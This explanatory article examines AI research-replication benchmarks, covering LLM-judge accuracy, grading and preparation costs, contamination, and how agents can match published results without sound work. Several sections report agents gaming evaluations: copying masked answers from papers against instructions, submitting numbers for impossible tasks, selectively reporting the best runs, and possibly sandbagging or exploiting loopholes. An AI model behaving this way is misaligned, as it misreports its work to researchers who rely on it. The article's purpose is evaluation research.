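The best models were about as accurate as the human annotators. Two independent groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the decisions, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Accuracy and agreement may be somewhat lower when grading replications, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria beforehand and none of their tasks involved rebuilding a scientific paper.

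Small error rates can distort a score. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, both on leaves that should pass and on leaves that should fail. An attempt that meets 20% of its criteria will get about 26%, because the judge wrongly passes some of the failures. One that meets 90% will get about 82%. Having hundreds of leaves reduces the random variation in a score, but it doesn't remove this bias towards the middle.

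Grades also depend on which model is the judge and how it is prompted. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models' mistakes on coding records overlapped by only 21% on average. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. Asking the same model three to five times and taking the majority answer made it more accurate, but this can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Asking about four or five criteria in one call made every tested model less accurate on coding records, often by more than ten points. The PaperBench judge avoids that problem by grading each leaf separately.

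Even a perfect judge would apply any mistakes in the rubric. Starace and colleagues tried to write criteria that would not fail good work or pass bad work, but they say they cannot rule out loopholes in a benchmark of this size. They also leave open whether agents might deliberately exploit loopholes or do badly.

### PaperBench scores in 2025 and 2026

When Starace and colleagues released PaperBench in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in their main set-up, at 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Many runs ended early because the model declared that it had finished or was stuck. A second set-up prevented the agent from stopping before its time was up and instructed it to work in small steps. o1's score rose to 24.4% while Claude's fell to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the set-up.

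Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning to compare with the AI models. Three people attempted each of four papers. They worked part-time, in most cases with the same type of graphics card, and could use AI assistants. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. Taking the best of three attempts at each paper favours the humans somewhat. o1 was ahead in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

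Full scores had risen only moderately by spring 2026. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 hours per paper and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool scored 29.5%. Their system, in which several specialized agents share notes through files, scored 33.7% with the GLM-5 model. These scores are not directly comparable with the human score of 41.4%, which comes from three papers and a different judge.

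Much higher scores also appear under the name PaperBench. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI model group, listed 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote, these scores come from the code-only variant, judged by Claude Opus 4.6. That variant does not involve rerunning the submissions or comparing their results with the papers.

The missing leaves can't explain the whole gap between 34% and 93%. If code development carries at least half the weight, an agent that passes 93% of those leaves would score at least 46% on the full benchmark, even if none of its code ran. Newer models probably account for much of the gap, since the previous Qwen model scored 64.8% on the same variant. A more lenient judge may account for some of it. Training data may also contribute, because the papers date from 2024 and the original code for almost all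 of them is online.

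## How much does end-result grading save?

A replication benchmark costs money at three stages. First, people prepare each paper by collecting the data and writing either numerical tasks or a rubric. Then the agent attempts the replication, using model calls and computer time. Finally, a person or a program grades the attempt. End-result grading can make preparation and grading cheaper, but it doesn't make the agent's run cheaper, because the agent must run the same experiments whether the grader reads its code or only its numbers.

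Starace and colleagues published figures for all three stages when they released PaperBench in 2025.

| Item | Cost per paper | Effect of end-result grading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric, once | Many tens of hours of expert labour | Replaces the rubric with numerical tasks |
| One 12-hour run by an agent using o1 | $400 in model calls | None |
| Grading one run by hand | $1,200 (12 hours at $100 an hour) | Cuts the cost to almost nothing |
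| Grading one run with the LLM judge | $66 | Cuts the cost to almost nothing |
| Grading one run on the code-only variant | $10 | Does not apply, as there are no results to compare |

The LLM judge, o3-mini, costs $66 per submission because it makes a separate decision on every leaf of the rubric and rereads the paper and the relevant files each time. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. With an average of 416 leaves per paper, that is about 16 cents per decision. GPT-4o-mini would have cost $8 per submission but was much less accurate than o3-mini, while o1 would have cost $830, twice as much as the agent's run, and was barely more accurate.

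With the o3-mini judge, running and grading one paper costs $466, and grading accounts for 14% of that. Three runs on each of the 20 papers cost $24,000 for the agent and $3,960 for the judge. Human graders would have cost $72,000 for the same 60 runs, which would have been 75% of the total. Using the LLM judge had therefore already saved most of what end-result grading could save at this stage.

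### The larger saving is in preparation

Starace and colleagues describe the rubrics as the most time-consuming part of building PaperBench. Each took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and they found it hard to train others to write equally good rubrics. If "many tens of hours" means 50, and the work costs the same $100 an hour as human grading, the rubrics cost $5,000 per paper and $100,000 in total. Grading all 646 of their runs at $66 each would cost about $43,000.

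End-result grading doesn't save the whole $5,000, because someone still has to write the numerical tasks. Let *R* be the cost of a rubric, *T* the cost of the tasks that replace it, *N* the number of runs on that paper, and *g* the cost of having the judge grade one run. The saving per run is then

(*R* − *T*)/*N* + *g*.

Suppose the tasks take 20 hours, so that *T* is $2,000. PaperBench had about 32 runs per paper, and at that number end-result grading saves $94 per run on preparation and $66 per run on grading. The two savings are equal at 45 runs per paper. A group that downloads a finished benchmark pays nothing for preparation, so it saves only the $66.

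The balance also changes when developers use the scores to train an agent, since training can involve thousands of runs. At 1,000 runs per paper, the saving from preparation falls to $3 per run. Falck and colleagues gave the agent 60 minutes for each training run and had their judge assess the run three times, with up to 10 minutes for each assessment. Grading could therefore take half as much machine time as the run, while a numerical comparison would take almost none.

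Rubric grading also has the one-off cost of checking that the judge can be trusted. Starace and colleagues did this by grading attempts at five papers by hand, which would cost $6,000 at their own rate. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per ranking of three or six runs and collected 117 rankings, a total of £17,550 before bonuses. Salunkhe and colleagues, who use an LLM to audit each run against one rubric shared by all papers, had three people grade 396 runs as a check. A program that compares two numbers doesn't need this kind of test, although somebody should still check that the tolerances are sensible.

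### What Ye and colleagues still had to pay for

ReplicationBench also required a lot of expert work. The papers' authors wrote most of the tasks, set the tolerances and supplied their source code, and they or other experts estimated how long each task would take a specialist. Much of this work came from inside the project, since 17 of the 20 papers have at least one author on the benchmark team. These authors already know the analysis and may not charge for their time, so the cost is easy to overlook and could be higher for a team that had to recruit outsiders.

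Masking the published values cost Ye and colleagues less than $5 per paper, or under $100 for the whole benchmark. They had a language model copy out each paper in paragraph-sized pieces, replacing the target numbers with a placeholder, and then had a model search the result for anything it had missed.

Reading the traces took more skilled labour. Ten authors each reviewed attempts by three models at one of their own papers, 30 traces in all. The benchmark can produce a score without this step, but a score alone would not have exposed the invented answers in early runs. Ye and colleagues do not report how many hours the reviews took.

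They also don't report how many hours or dollars end-result grading saved. They write that it reduces the costs of producing and scoring the benchmark, and their earlier paper on ResearchBench makes the stronger claim that it "significantly reduces expert effort", but neither claim is backed by measurements. Nobody appears to have prepared the same papers both ways and compared the time and money spent.

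The closest thing to a comparison comes from Artisan-Bench, a benchmark of software-engineering papers. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026), an experienced researcher tried to reproduce the results of every candidate paper by hand before including it, with a limit of eight hours per paper. That limit is far below the many tens of hours needed for a PaperBench rubric. But the eight hours cover only checking that a result can be obtained, and the papers come from a different field than PaperBench's.

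ReplicationBench has an average of 5.6 tasks per paper, so if a rubric takes 50 hours, numerical tasks save time as long as each takes less than about nine hours to write and check. An author with working code could prepare the star count from the Gaia data much faster. The hardest tasks may take longer, especially if the author has to work out how much the results of two correct programs could differ. End-result grading probably does save preparation time, but how much is unknown.

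### Letting a model draft the tasks

Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the remaining labour with the ReplicationBench-Plus extension, which has 58 tasks from 11 papers. They chose papers published with ShowYourWork, a system that regenerates a paper's results from the data whenever the manuscript is compiled. For each paper, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of the data and the full text, including the results. The model drafted up to ten tasks, and experts then reviewed and edited them.

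The scores are similar to those on the original benchmark.

| Model | ReplicationBench | ReplicationBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 25% |
| o3 | 16% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 12% |

The seven models average 19% on the extension and 18% on the original. Ye and colleagues think the extension may be slightly easier, perhaps because the analysis in ShowYourWork papers is already organized into clear steps. The experts' difficulty ratings are also a little lower for the extension, averaging 3.9 compared with 4.1. The order of the models changes more than the average does, with GPT-5 moving from fourth place to first. However, the extension scores come from a single run of each model, and Ye and colleagues warn that they can vary by about five points between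 runs.

Similar scores don't establish that the drafted tasks are as good as the authors' own. Flawed tasks that no agent can pass lower the average score, and tasks that are easy to guess raise it, so the two could cancel out. A better test would be to have a model draft tasks for the original 20 papers and compare them with the authors' tasks. Ye and colleagues expect the hybrid method to be substantially cheaper, but again they don't report how many hours the experts spent editing. The method also requires papers whose results can be regenerated automatically, and these are a small part of the literature.

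### Prices in 2026

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) still uses the PaperBench figures. It estimates that a full evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500, and that comparing six models with three runs each costs more than $150,000. These estimates rely on 2025 prices for o1 and o3-mini, so they reflect the benchmark's cost at its release more than its cost with current models.

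Runs on other benchmarks are much cheaper, so the cost of grading matters more. On the hard level of CORE-Bench, where the agent has the authors' code, Hugging Face lists costs of $2 to $510 for a run on all 45 papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs, includes runs with Anthropic's coding tool, *Claude Code*. A full run cost $87, or about $2 per paper, with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 78%, and $332 with the older Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 42%. Tests on social-science papers in *PaperRepro* (2026) cost a similar $1.20 to $2.03 per paper when the agents had the authors' code and data.

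Adding a judge at $66 per paper to that $87 pass over CORE-Bench would cost $2,970, or 34 times as much as the run itself. Judging was only 14% of the cost in PaperBench because the runs were so expensive. A judge would also add a lot to the cost of ReplicationBench. In its forerunner, the model that used the most tokens averaged 1.6 million per paper. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that comes to between $5 and $24 per paper, depending on how many of the tokens were output.

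Those are the token prices in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). At those prices, the PaperBench judge's 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $180. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. If 90% of the input qualified for that discount, the total would be about $62, which is close to the cost of the judge Starace and colleagues used in 2025.

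Smaller models can reduce the price. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that two judges made a total of 5,586 decisions about long written answers from AI research tools for $130, or about 4 cents per decision for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than 1 cent for Gemini 3 Flash. At those rates, grading with an average PaperBench rubric would cost $17 with Sonnet or $3 with Gemini, though a judge usually has more to read in a code repository than in a written answer. The two judges ranked the tools in the same order, but Gemini gave higher scores, and the study did not establish which judge was more accurate.

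Having a model write the rubric cuts the cost much further. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, a model wrote rubrics for 100 software-repair tasks at a median cost of about 25 cents each, or $1.16 without the discount for repeated text. A research paper is a far bigger subject than a software repair, but even a rubric that cost 100 times as much would come to between $25 and $116, compared with $5,000 for the human labour in the earlier example. If machine-written rubrics are good enough, most of the saving that Ye and colleagues claim over human-written ones disappears, leaving the cost of the judge.

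### Excluded papers and wrong answers

The main non-financial drawback of end-result grading is that it limits which papers a benchmark can use. Ye and colleagues accepted only papers with several numerical results, and removed the figures from the text. That rules out a paper whose main finding is the shape of a curve or a visible structure in an image, unless someone can turn the finding into numbers. A rubric can handle such findings by describing the pattern that should appear. Using one doesn't remove every restriction, since Starace and colleagues also excluded purely theoretical papers and those that mainly present new software.

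The number of papers lost depends on how many results the grader needs. Salunkhe and colleagues need only one per paper. Of the 687 machine-learning papers whose details their screening program could verify, they rejected about 5% for having no experiments and another 5% because data or other materials were unavailable. A benchmark that needs enough numbers to cover all of a paper's main contributions will probably lose more. Ye and colleagues set this requirement but don't report how many papers they rejected for not meeting it.

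Expensive experiments are a further problem, because an agent that cannot finish the experiment has no number to submit, whereas a rubric can still give it credit for the code. ReplicationBench has its six-hour limit, and Artisan-Bench leaves out 12 papers because their experiments take too long to run, in one case more than 125 hours. Salunkhe and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's main claim. They still allow up to 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, which costs $192 at their rate of $2 an hour. Scores from these benchmarks therefore measure how well agents replicate research that is quick to compute and easy to express in numbers, and agents may do better or worse on other work.

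Mistakes in the answer key can add costs after a benchmark is released, as happened with CORE-Bench. In a ReplicationBench paper with two tasks, one wrong answer in the key takes half the available score from every agent that does the work correctly. A wrong leaf in a rubric usually does less damage because it is one of hundreds. Correcting the scores would cost almost nothing with a program that compares the stored numbers with a new answer, and about $5 with the PaperBench judge regrading one leaf in 32 runs. Most of the expense is in finding the mistake, because an expert has to notice that good attempts are failing and then repeat enough of the original analysis to show that the published value, or the benchmark's copy of it, is wrong.

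## How often can an agent match the number without doing the work?

An agent can submit the published value without computing it, by remembering it from training, copying it from the paper or guessing it from general knowledge. An astrophysicist who had never read *Cover Your Basis* would probably guess that the first peak in the distribution of black-hole masses is near 10 times the Sun's mass, because other studies of the same mergers find one there. Agents often turn to these shortcuts after trying to do the work and failing.

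### Answering without running any code

Ye and colleagues estimated how often this could happen using what they call a no-computation baseline. They removed the tools for running code and required each model to submit a best guess for every ReplicationBench task. They did this ten times per paper, both with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that some models write before they answer. The last column of the table gives each model's average score in full runs, where it could use the data and run code.

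| Model | No computation, without thinking | No computation, with thinking | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1% | 5.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 6.0% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 8.0% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6% | 8.1% | 19% |
| o3 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 16% |

Ye and colleagues call these memorization rates, but the test can't distinguish a remembered number from a well-informed guess or a number worked out from other figures in the paper. Any of these would earn credit even though the model hadn't done the analysis.

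Agents rarely match the number by guessing, but their scores in full runs are also low. o4-mini matched 8% of the answers without computing anything and 14% in full runs. For GPT-5, the figures are 1.8% and 18%. Guessing could therefore explain roughly 8 of o4-mini's 14 percentage points, which is more than half its score. The actual share may be smaller, because the tasks that are easiest to guess may also be the easiest to compute, and the instructions for full runs forbade guessing.

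Subtracting the baseline gives a pessimistic estimate of what each model computed. That leaves o4-mini with 6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 17% and GPT-5 with 16%. GPT-5 would then rank second among the seven models instead of fourth.

Ye and colleagues conclude that "leakage is not a concern in our setup". That is reasonable for their main finding that these models could replicate few of the results, because removing lucky guesses would only lower the scores. It is less reasonable for comparing models whose scores differ by a few points, or for trusting a particular pass by o3 or o4-mini.

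They also warn that the baseline is not a strict upper bound on contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data. An agent in a full run has more information to guess from than a model without tools. For example, it could compute a quantity in three ways and submit the result closest to a number it has partly memorized. A partial result could also narrow the range of plausible guesses.

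The averages also don't show how the rate varies between tasks. A rate of 8% could mean that a model has a small chance of guessing the answer to each task, or that it always knows the answers to about nine of the 111 tasks. In the second case, the benchmark builders could replace those nine.

### Leaving the answers in the paper

The baseline rates are this low partly because Ye and colleagues masked the published values in the agent's copy of the paper. The language model that did the masking also received the abstract, the task descriptions and the expected answers, so it could recognize a target wherever it appeared. The later search for missed values tested how well the masking had worked. Indirect clues are the hardest to find in such a search. For example, if a paper gives the size of a full catalogue and the percentage of stars that passed a filter, a reader can multiply the two to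 recover the masked count.

Masking also affects only the copy that the agent receives. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how agents with web access can come across pages during a task that identify the benchmark, the source of a question, or the answer itself. In a replication task, finding the source is as bad as finding the answer, because the original paper contains the published values. Falck and colleagues remove the target figure from the paper, but they use well-known papers and leave the agent's internet access on. Their judge can look for copying in the record of the run, which a program that compares numbers can't do.

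Ye and colleagues tested the effect of masking by running the benchmark once with the original, unmasked papers.

| Model | Masked papers (average) | Unmasked papers (one run) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | +27 |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | +9 |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | +7 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% | −3 |
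| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% | −3 |

The rest of the set-up was the same, including instructions that said it was cheating to use values quoted in the paper. A large increase therefore suggests that the model broke the rules. If every answer was in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have gained 27 points by copying the answers to about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have failed. Ye and colleagues report that agents often copied only after several failed attempts at the task.

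Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, submitted answers to 99% of the tasks but scored only 16%, so it can't have copied many of them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show no sign of widespread copying either.

Single runs are too noisy to support finer distinctions. The masked scores have standard deviations of two to three points, so the three small declines are probably noise. The increases of seven to nine points are less likely to be noise, but each also comes from a single run. A model that didn't copy in this run might still copy under a different prompt or on harder tasks.

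Newer agents sometimes copy too. Ten of the tasks in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* are impossible because data or code is missing, so any number an agent submits for them can't come from the requested analysis. Without the paper, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reported the problem on all ten tasks in each of three runs. When the researchers gave them the paper, Claude Code gave wrong answers in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3. In a separate test, the researchers also encouraged the agents to choose analyses that agreed with the published findings. Claude Code then failed 9 of 30 attempts and Codex 12.

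The overall score would not have revealed this problem. Adding the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy across all 221 tasks from 93.4% to 94.5%, because the improvement on the possible tasks outweighed the errors on the impossible ones.

There is also evidence that an agent may not copy the published result even when it can see it. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data from 180 studies and told it to test one claim from each with its own code. They measured results as Cohen's *d*, a standardized measure of effect size, and counted a match if the model came within 0.05 of the published value. It matched 24% of the studies with the full paper and 22% with only the abstract. If the model had often copied from the results section, the full paper should have helped much more.

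The difference may be because Holtdirk and colleagues always supplied data to analyse, while the impossible social-science tasks left agents with no legitimate way to produce a number. That would fit with ReplicationBench, where agents often copied after their own attempts had failed.

### What share of the passes did the agent earn?

The effect of lucky matches depends on how often the agent does sound work. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are sound, *s* the share of sound attempts that pass, and *f* the share of all other attempts that pass anyway. Sound attempts that pass make up *ps* of the total, and undeserved passes make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of passes that the agent earned is therefore

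*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that 95% of sound attempts pass and that 8% of unsound ones do, which is close to the highest rates in the no-computation baseline. If a weak agent makes 1,000 attempts and 150 are sound, about 143 of those pass, along with 68 of the other 850, so 68% of its passes come from sound attempts. If a strong agent makes 1,000 attempts and 800 are sound, 760 of those pass, along with 16 of the other 200, so 98% of its passes come from sound attempts.

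An unsound attempt has the same chance of matching by luck for both agents. But the weak agent has 850 unsound attempts, compared with 200 for the strong agent, and fewer earned passes, so luck accounts for a larger share of its score. The weak agent earned only 14 of the 21 percentage points in its score, while the strong agent earned 76 of its 78.

The next table shows the share of earned passes for other values of *p* and *f*, with *s* still at 95%.

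| Sound attempts (*p*) | *f* = 2% | *f* = 8% | *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 89% | 68% | 46% |
| 50% | 98% | 92% | 83% |
| 80% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The same reasoning applies to the ReplicationBench scores. The total score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). If *s* is 95% and *f* equals each model's baseline rate with thinking, the share of passes that came from doing the work is 47% for o4-mini, 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92% for GPT-5.

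These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that an agent submits its best guess whenever it fails. o4-mini left 39% of the tasks unanswered, and an empty answer can't match. If its guesses would have been equally good on skipped and answered tasks, its share of earned passes rises to about 71%. But if it skipped the tasks where it had no good guess, the true figure could be closer to 47%.

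A higher *f* also makes it harder to tell agents apart. When *f* is 8%, raising the share of sound attempts from 15% to 80% raises the score by 57 points. When *f* is 50%, the same improvement adds only 29 points. If *f* reached 95%, every agent would score 95% regardless of its share of sound attempts.

This could become a problem as models improve, because a model that has learned more science may be better at both doing the analysis and guessing its result. A rate measured on o3 is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a model trained a year later, so the baseline needs repeating for each new model.

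### Have the models already seen the answers?

Replication benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, notes that the benchmarks' answers come from published papers, which are very likely to be in the training data. The survey also calls current methods for detecting memorized test material noisy and contested.

The benchmark files can also leak. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, they found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. Ye and colleagues have made the ReplicationBench dataset public, so a model trained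 since then may have seen the tasks and expected answers as well as the papers.

Direct tests on replication tasks have mostly found little sign of memorization. One test compares an agent's scores on papers published before and after its model's training cutoff, the date when the training data should end. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Code scored 93.3% on tasks from the earlier papers and 96.2% on tasks from the later ones. Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. If the agents had relied heavily on memory, they should have done better on the earlier papers.

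Newer papers may also be easier or harder than older ones, which could hide an effect of contamination. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, therefore compares papers of similar difficulty. It found no strong sign of contamination, but the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* makes a similar comparison and reaches the same broad conclusion. It adds that an agent would find it hard to use a remembered result, because the agent would have to write code that produced that result. This protection is weaker in ReplicationBench, where the agent enters its numbers into a form. The comparison can't rule out that a model saw the results in later stages of training, after the main cutoff.

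Holtdirk and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 what it remembered about each of their 180 studies, giving it the reference and the claim but no data. The model reported knowing 14 of the papers, and none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one. However, the prompt told the model not to guess and allowed it to answer "unknown", whereas Ye and colleagues required a guess every time. This test might therefore miss a vague memory that would sometimes produce a match in the no-computation baseline. Holtdirk and colleagues also acknowledge that having seen a study could help a model write suitable code even if it can't recall the result.

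Tests that remove names and titles give more mixed evidence. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested whether agents could identify 54 papers from anonymized code and data. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for six, and Codex for none. But when the researchers anonymized the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench, accuracy on individual tasks fell from 100% to 88.9% for Claude Code and to 76.5% for Codex.

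The researchers attribute this decline to agents retrieving or inferring answers from the identifying details. But much of Codex's decline may have occurred because anonymization made the packages harder to run. Afterward, Codex failed to run the code or produce the expected output on 16.7% of tasks, compared with none before. Claude Code failed in this way on only 1.2% of tasks, so most of its decline came from wrong answers, which fits the researchers' explanation better. Even so, the test doesn't show that Claude Code had memorized the answers it no longer got right.

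### Changing the data so that the remembered answer is wrong

A more direct test is to change the data and see whether the agent's answer changes too. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark with a fixed set of answers for each question. The agent has to use data on gene activity in individual cells to answer questions such as which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels.

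Zhang and Li made several versions of each dataset:

- In the neutral version, they shuffled and renamed entries without changing the correct answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the reversed version, they changed the data to support a different answer, for example by swapping two genes.

Before running the agents, the researchers chose a statistic for each question that determines its answer, such as which cell type has the highest average activity for a gene. They then recalculated it on every altered file to confirm that the change had worked.

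The agents based on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing from the dataset, they earned 77% of the credit. In one run, the agent noticed that a gene was absent from the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the data supported a different answer, the agents gave that answer in 61% of runs and the original answer in 30%.

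Zhang and Li combine these results into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a correct answer only if it also changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on ordinary accuracy and 35% on evidence-grounded accuracy, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87% and 56%.

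Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why agents kept the original answer when the data were reversed. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. Reasonable distrust of data that contradict well-established biology seems to explain less, since most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents were only slightly more likely to accept reversals that looked biologically ordinary.

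These figures probably overstate the problem for replication benchmarks. An agent can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the other options, but it can't find a number like 864,268 that way. Zhang and Li also tested agents on four problems with numerical answers and artificial data, so there was no published result to remember. After they changed those data, no agent earned credit for the original answer. The agents also found these problems much harder, and even Claude Opus 5.5 scored 42% on the unaltered data.

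Checking results against the data can also help. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that proposes ecological hypotheses and tests them on data it has not yet used. Its developers reversed five well-known relationships in the dataset by changing dates, locations and species information. The system rejected most of the hypotheses it proposed, and those it accepted matched the altered data.

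A replication benchmark could use the same idea. In the Gaia task, the benchmark builder could secretly delete a random tenth of the stars and rerun the original code. The correct count would fall to about 778,000, and an agent that remembered or copied 864,268 would fail. AutoExperiment's shortened experiments already have a similar effect, because their results never appeared in the papers.

The alteration must move the answer well outside the tolerance, and the agent must not be able to detect it from the files. During development, one agent tested by Zhang and Li discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. The altered data should also remain consistent. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), a test of questions about football data, replaces facts such as players' birthplaces and clubs' stadiums but updates related fields together and keeps the links between tables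 intact.

Benchmark builders would need to repeat only the matching attempts on altered data, because a failed attempt has no pass to check. For an agent that passes 22% of its tasks, they would repeat that 22%.

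## Can a faulty method give the right number?

An agent can run real code on the real data without following the paper's method. It may skip a step, replace a difficult calculation with a simpler one, or run a different experiment that happens to give a similar result. These faults are harder to detect than guessing or copying, because the agent did compute the number. Masking the published values doesn't prevent most of them, and a baseline that removes the agent's computing tools can't measure them.

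### Four ways to match by mistake

A skipped step may hardly affect the result. Suppose a paper reports that the median speed of a group of stars is 50.0 kilometres per second, and a replication passes if its answer is within 0.5 of that. The dataset contains 10,000 stars, and the paper's method removes 300 with unreliable measurements, whose recorded speeds are all far too high. The speeds of the other 9,700 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.

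An agent that leaves out the filter takes the median of all 10,000 stars. The 5,000 stars below that median all have reliable measurements, because the unreliable ones are at the top of the range. So 5,000 of the 9,700 reliable stars, or 51.5%, fall below the agent's median. In a normal distribution, that point is only 0.039 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent submits 50.4 and passes.

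The agent's median falls within the tolerance despite the error because the filter removes so few stars. If more than about 3.8% of them had needed removing, the median would have fallen outside the tolerance. The agent's code is still wrong, and anyone who reused it on a dataset with more bad measurements would get the wrong speeds.

Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a survey detects 1,000 distinct objects, and the paper divides by 0.8 because the telescope misses a fifth of them, which gives 1,250. An agent forgets this correction and also fails to remove 250 duplicates from the catalogue, so it also gets 1,250. Cancellation requires two errors of similar size in opposite directions, so it is probably much rarer than a harmless omission.

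A wide tolerance makes it more likely that a faulty method will produce a matching number. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), agents reproduced published calculations in computational physics. Of 571 numerical claims, 75.8% came within 5% of the published value and 83.2% came within 10%, so doubling the margin adds about 42 matches. The size of the deviation doesn't show which of these matches come from sound attempts.

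The same study includes 63 results for lattice constants, which describe the size of the repeating unit in a crystal. Their median deviation was 0.25%, and all but one came within 5%. A 5% margin is loose for this quantity because the standard approximations for how electrons interact often give lattice constants within 2% or 3% of each other. An agent could therefore use a different approximation from the paper's and still match.

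Finally, an agent may try several versions of an analysis and submit the one that agrees with the paper. If each faulty version independently has an 8% chance of falling within the tolerance, the chance that at least one of ten will match is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The agent has to know the target to do this, so masking the results helps unless the model remembers the value. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* gives the agent only a description of the methods with the results removed, partly to stop it from revising its code until the numbers agree.

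An agent can have good reasons to revise an analysis. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) counts the runs that agents later replace, and the reasons for replacing them include a missed detail in the method and a choice that only seemed plausible at first. A careful researcher would replace those runs too. It is a problem when an agent rejects a version because of its result. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell why the agent rejected the earlier versions.

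*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes such selection in InnovationEval, an evaluation involving original research. Agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

### What the papers' authors found in the runs

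The ten authors who reviewed runs for Ye and colleagues rated how well the agent understood the task, how well it carried out the work, and whether it had cheated. A 4 on the last scale means the reviewer saw no sign of cheating.

| Average rating | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.08 | 4.26 |
| Execution (out of 5) | 3.03 | 2.81 | 3.39 |
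| Absence of cheating (out of 4) | 3.85 | 3.51 | 3.58 |

Execution ratings averaged about 3, which the rating guide defines as solid work with minor issues. A 2 means important errors or gaps remain. Authors with several papers in the benchmark reviewed the one where agents had scored highest, so the ratings may be somewhat too favourable.

Ye and colleagues report the same ratings in their earlier workshop paper on ResearchBench and add that 80% of the reviewed runs were clean. About 10% raised minor concerns, such as an unexplained jump in the reasoning, and about 10% were strongly suspicious or involved blatant cheating. After improving the prompts and the masking, they saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in the final runs for ReplicationBench.

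A clean run is honest, but its method may still be wrong. The reviewers found that agents often left out steps that require specialist knowledge, or deliberately simplified the main method even when the instructions gave the full procedure. Some mistakes were so subtle that probably only another expert would notice them.

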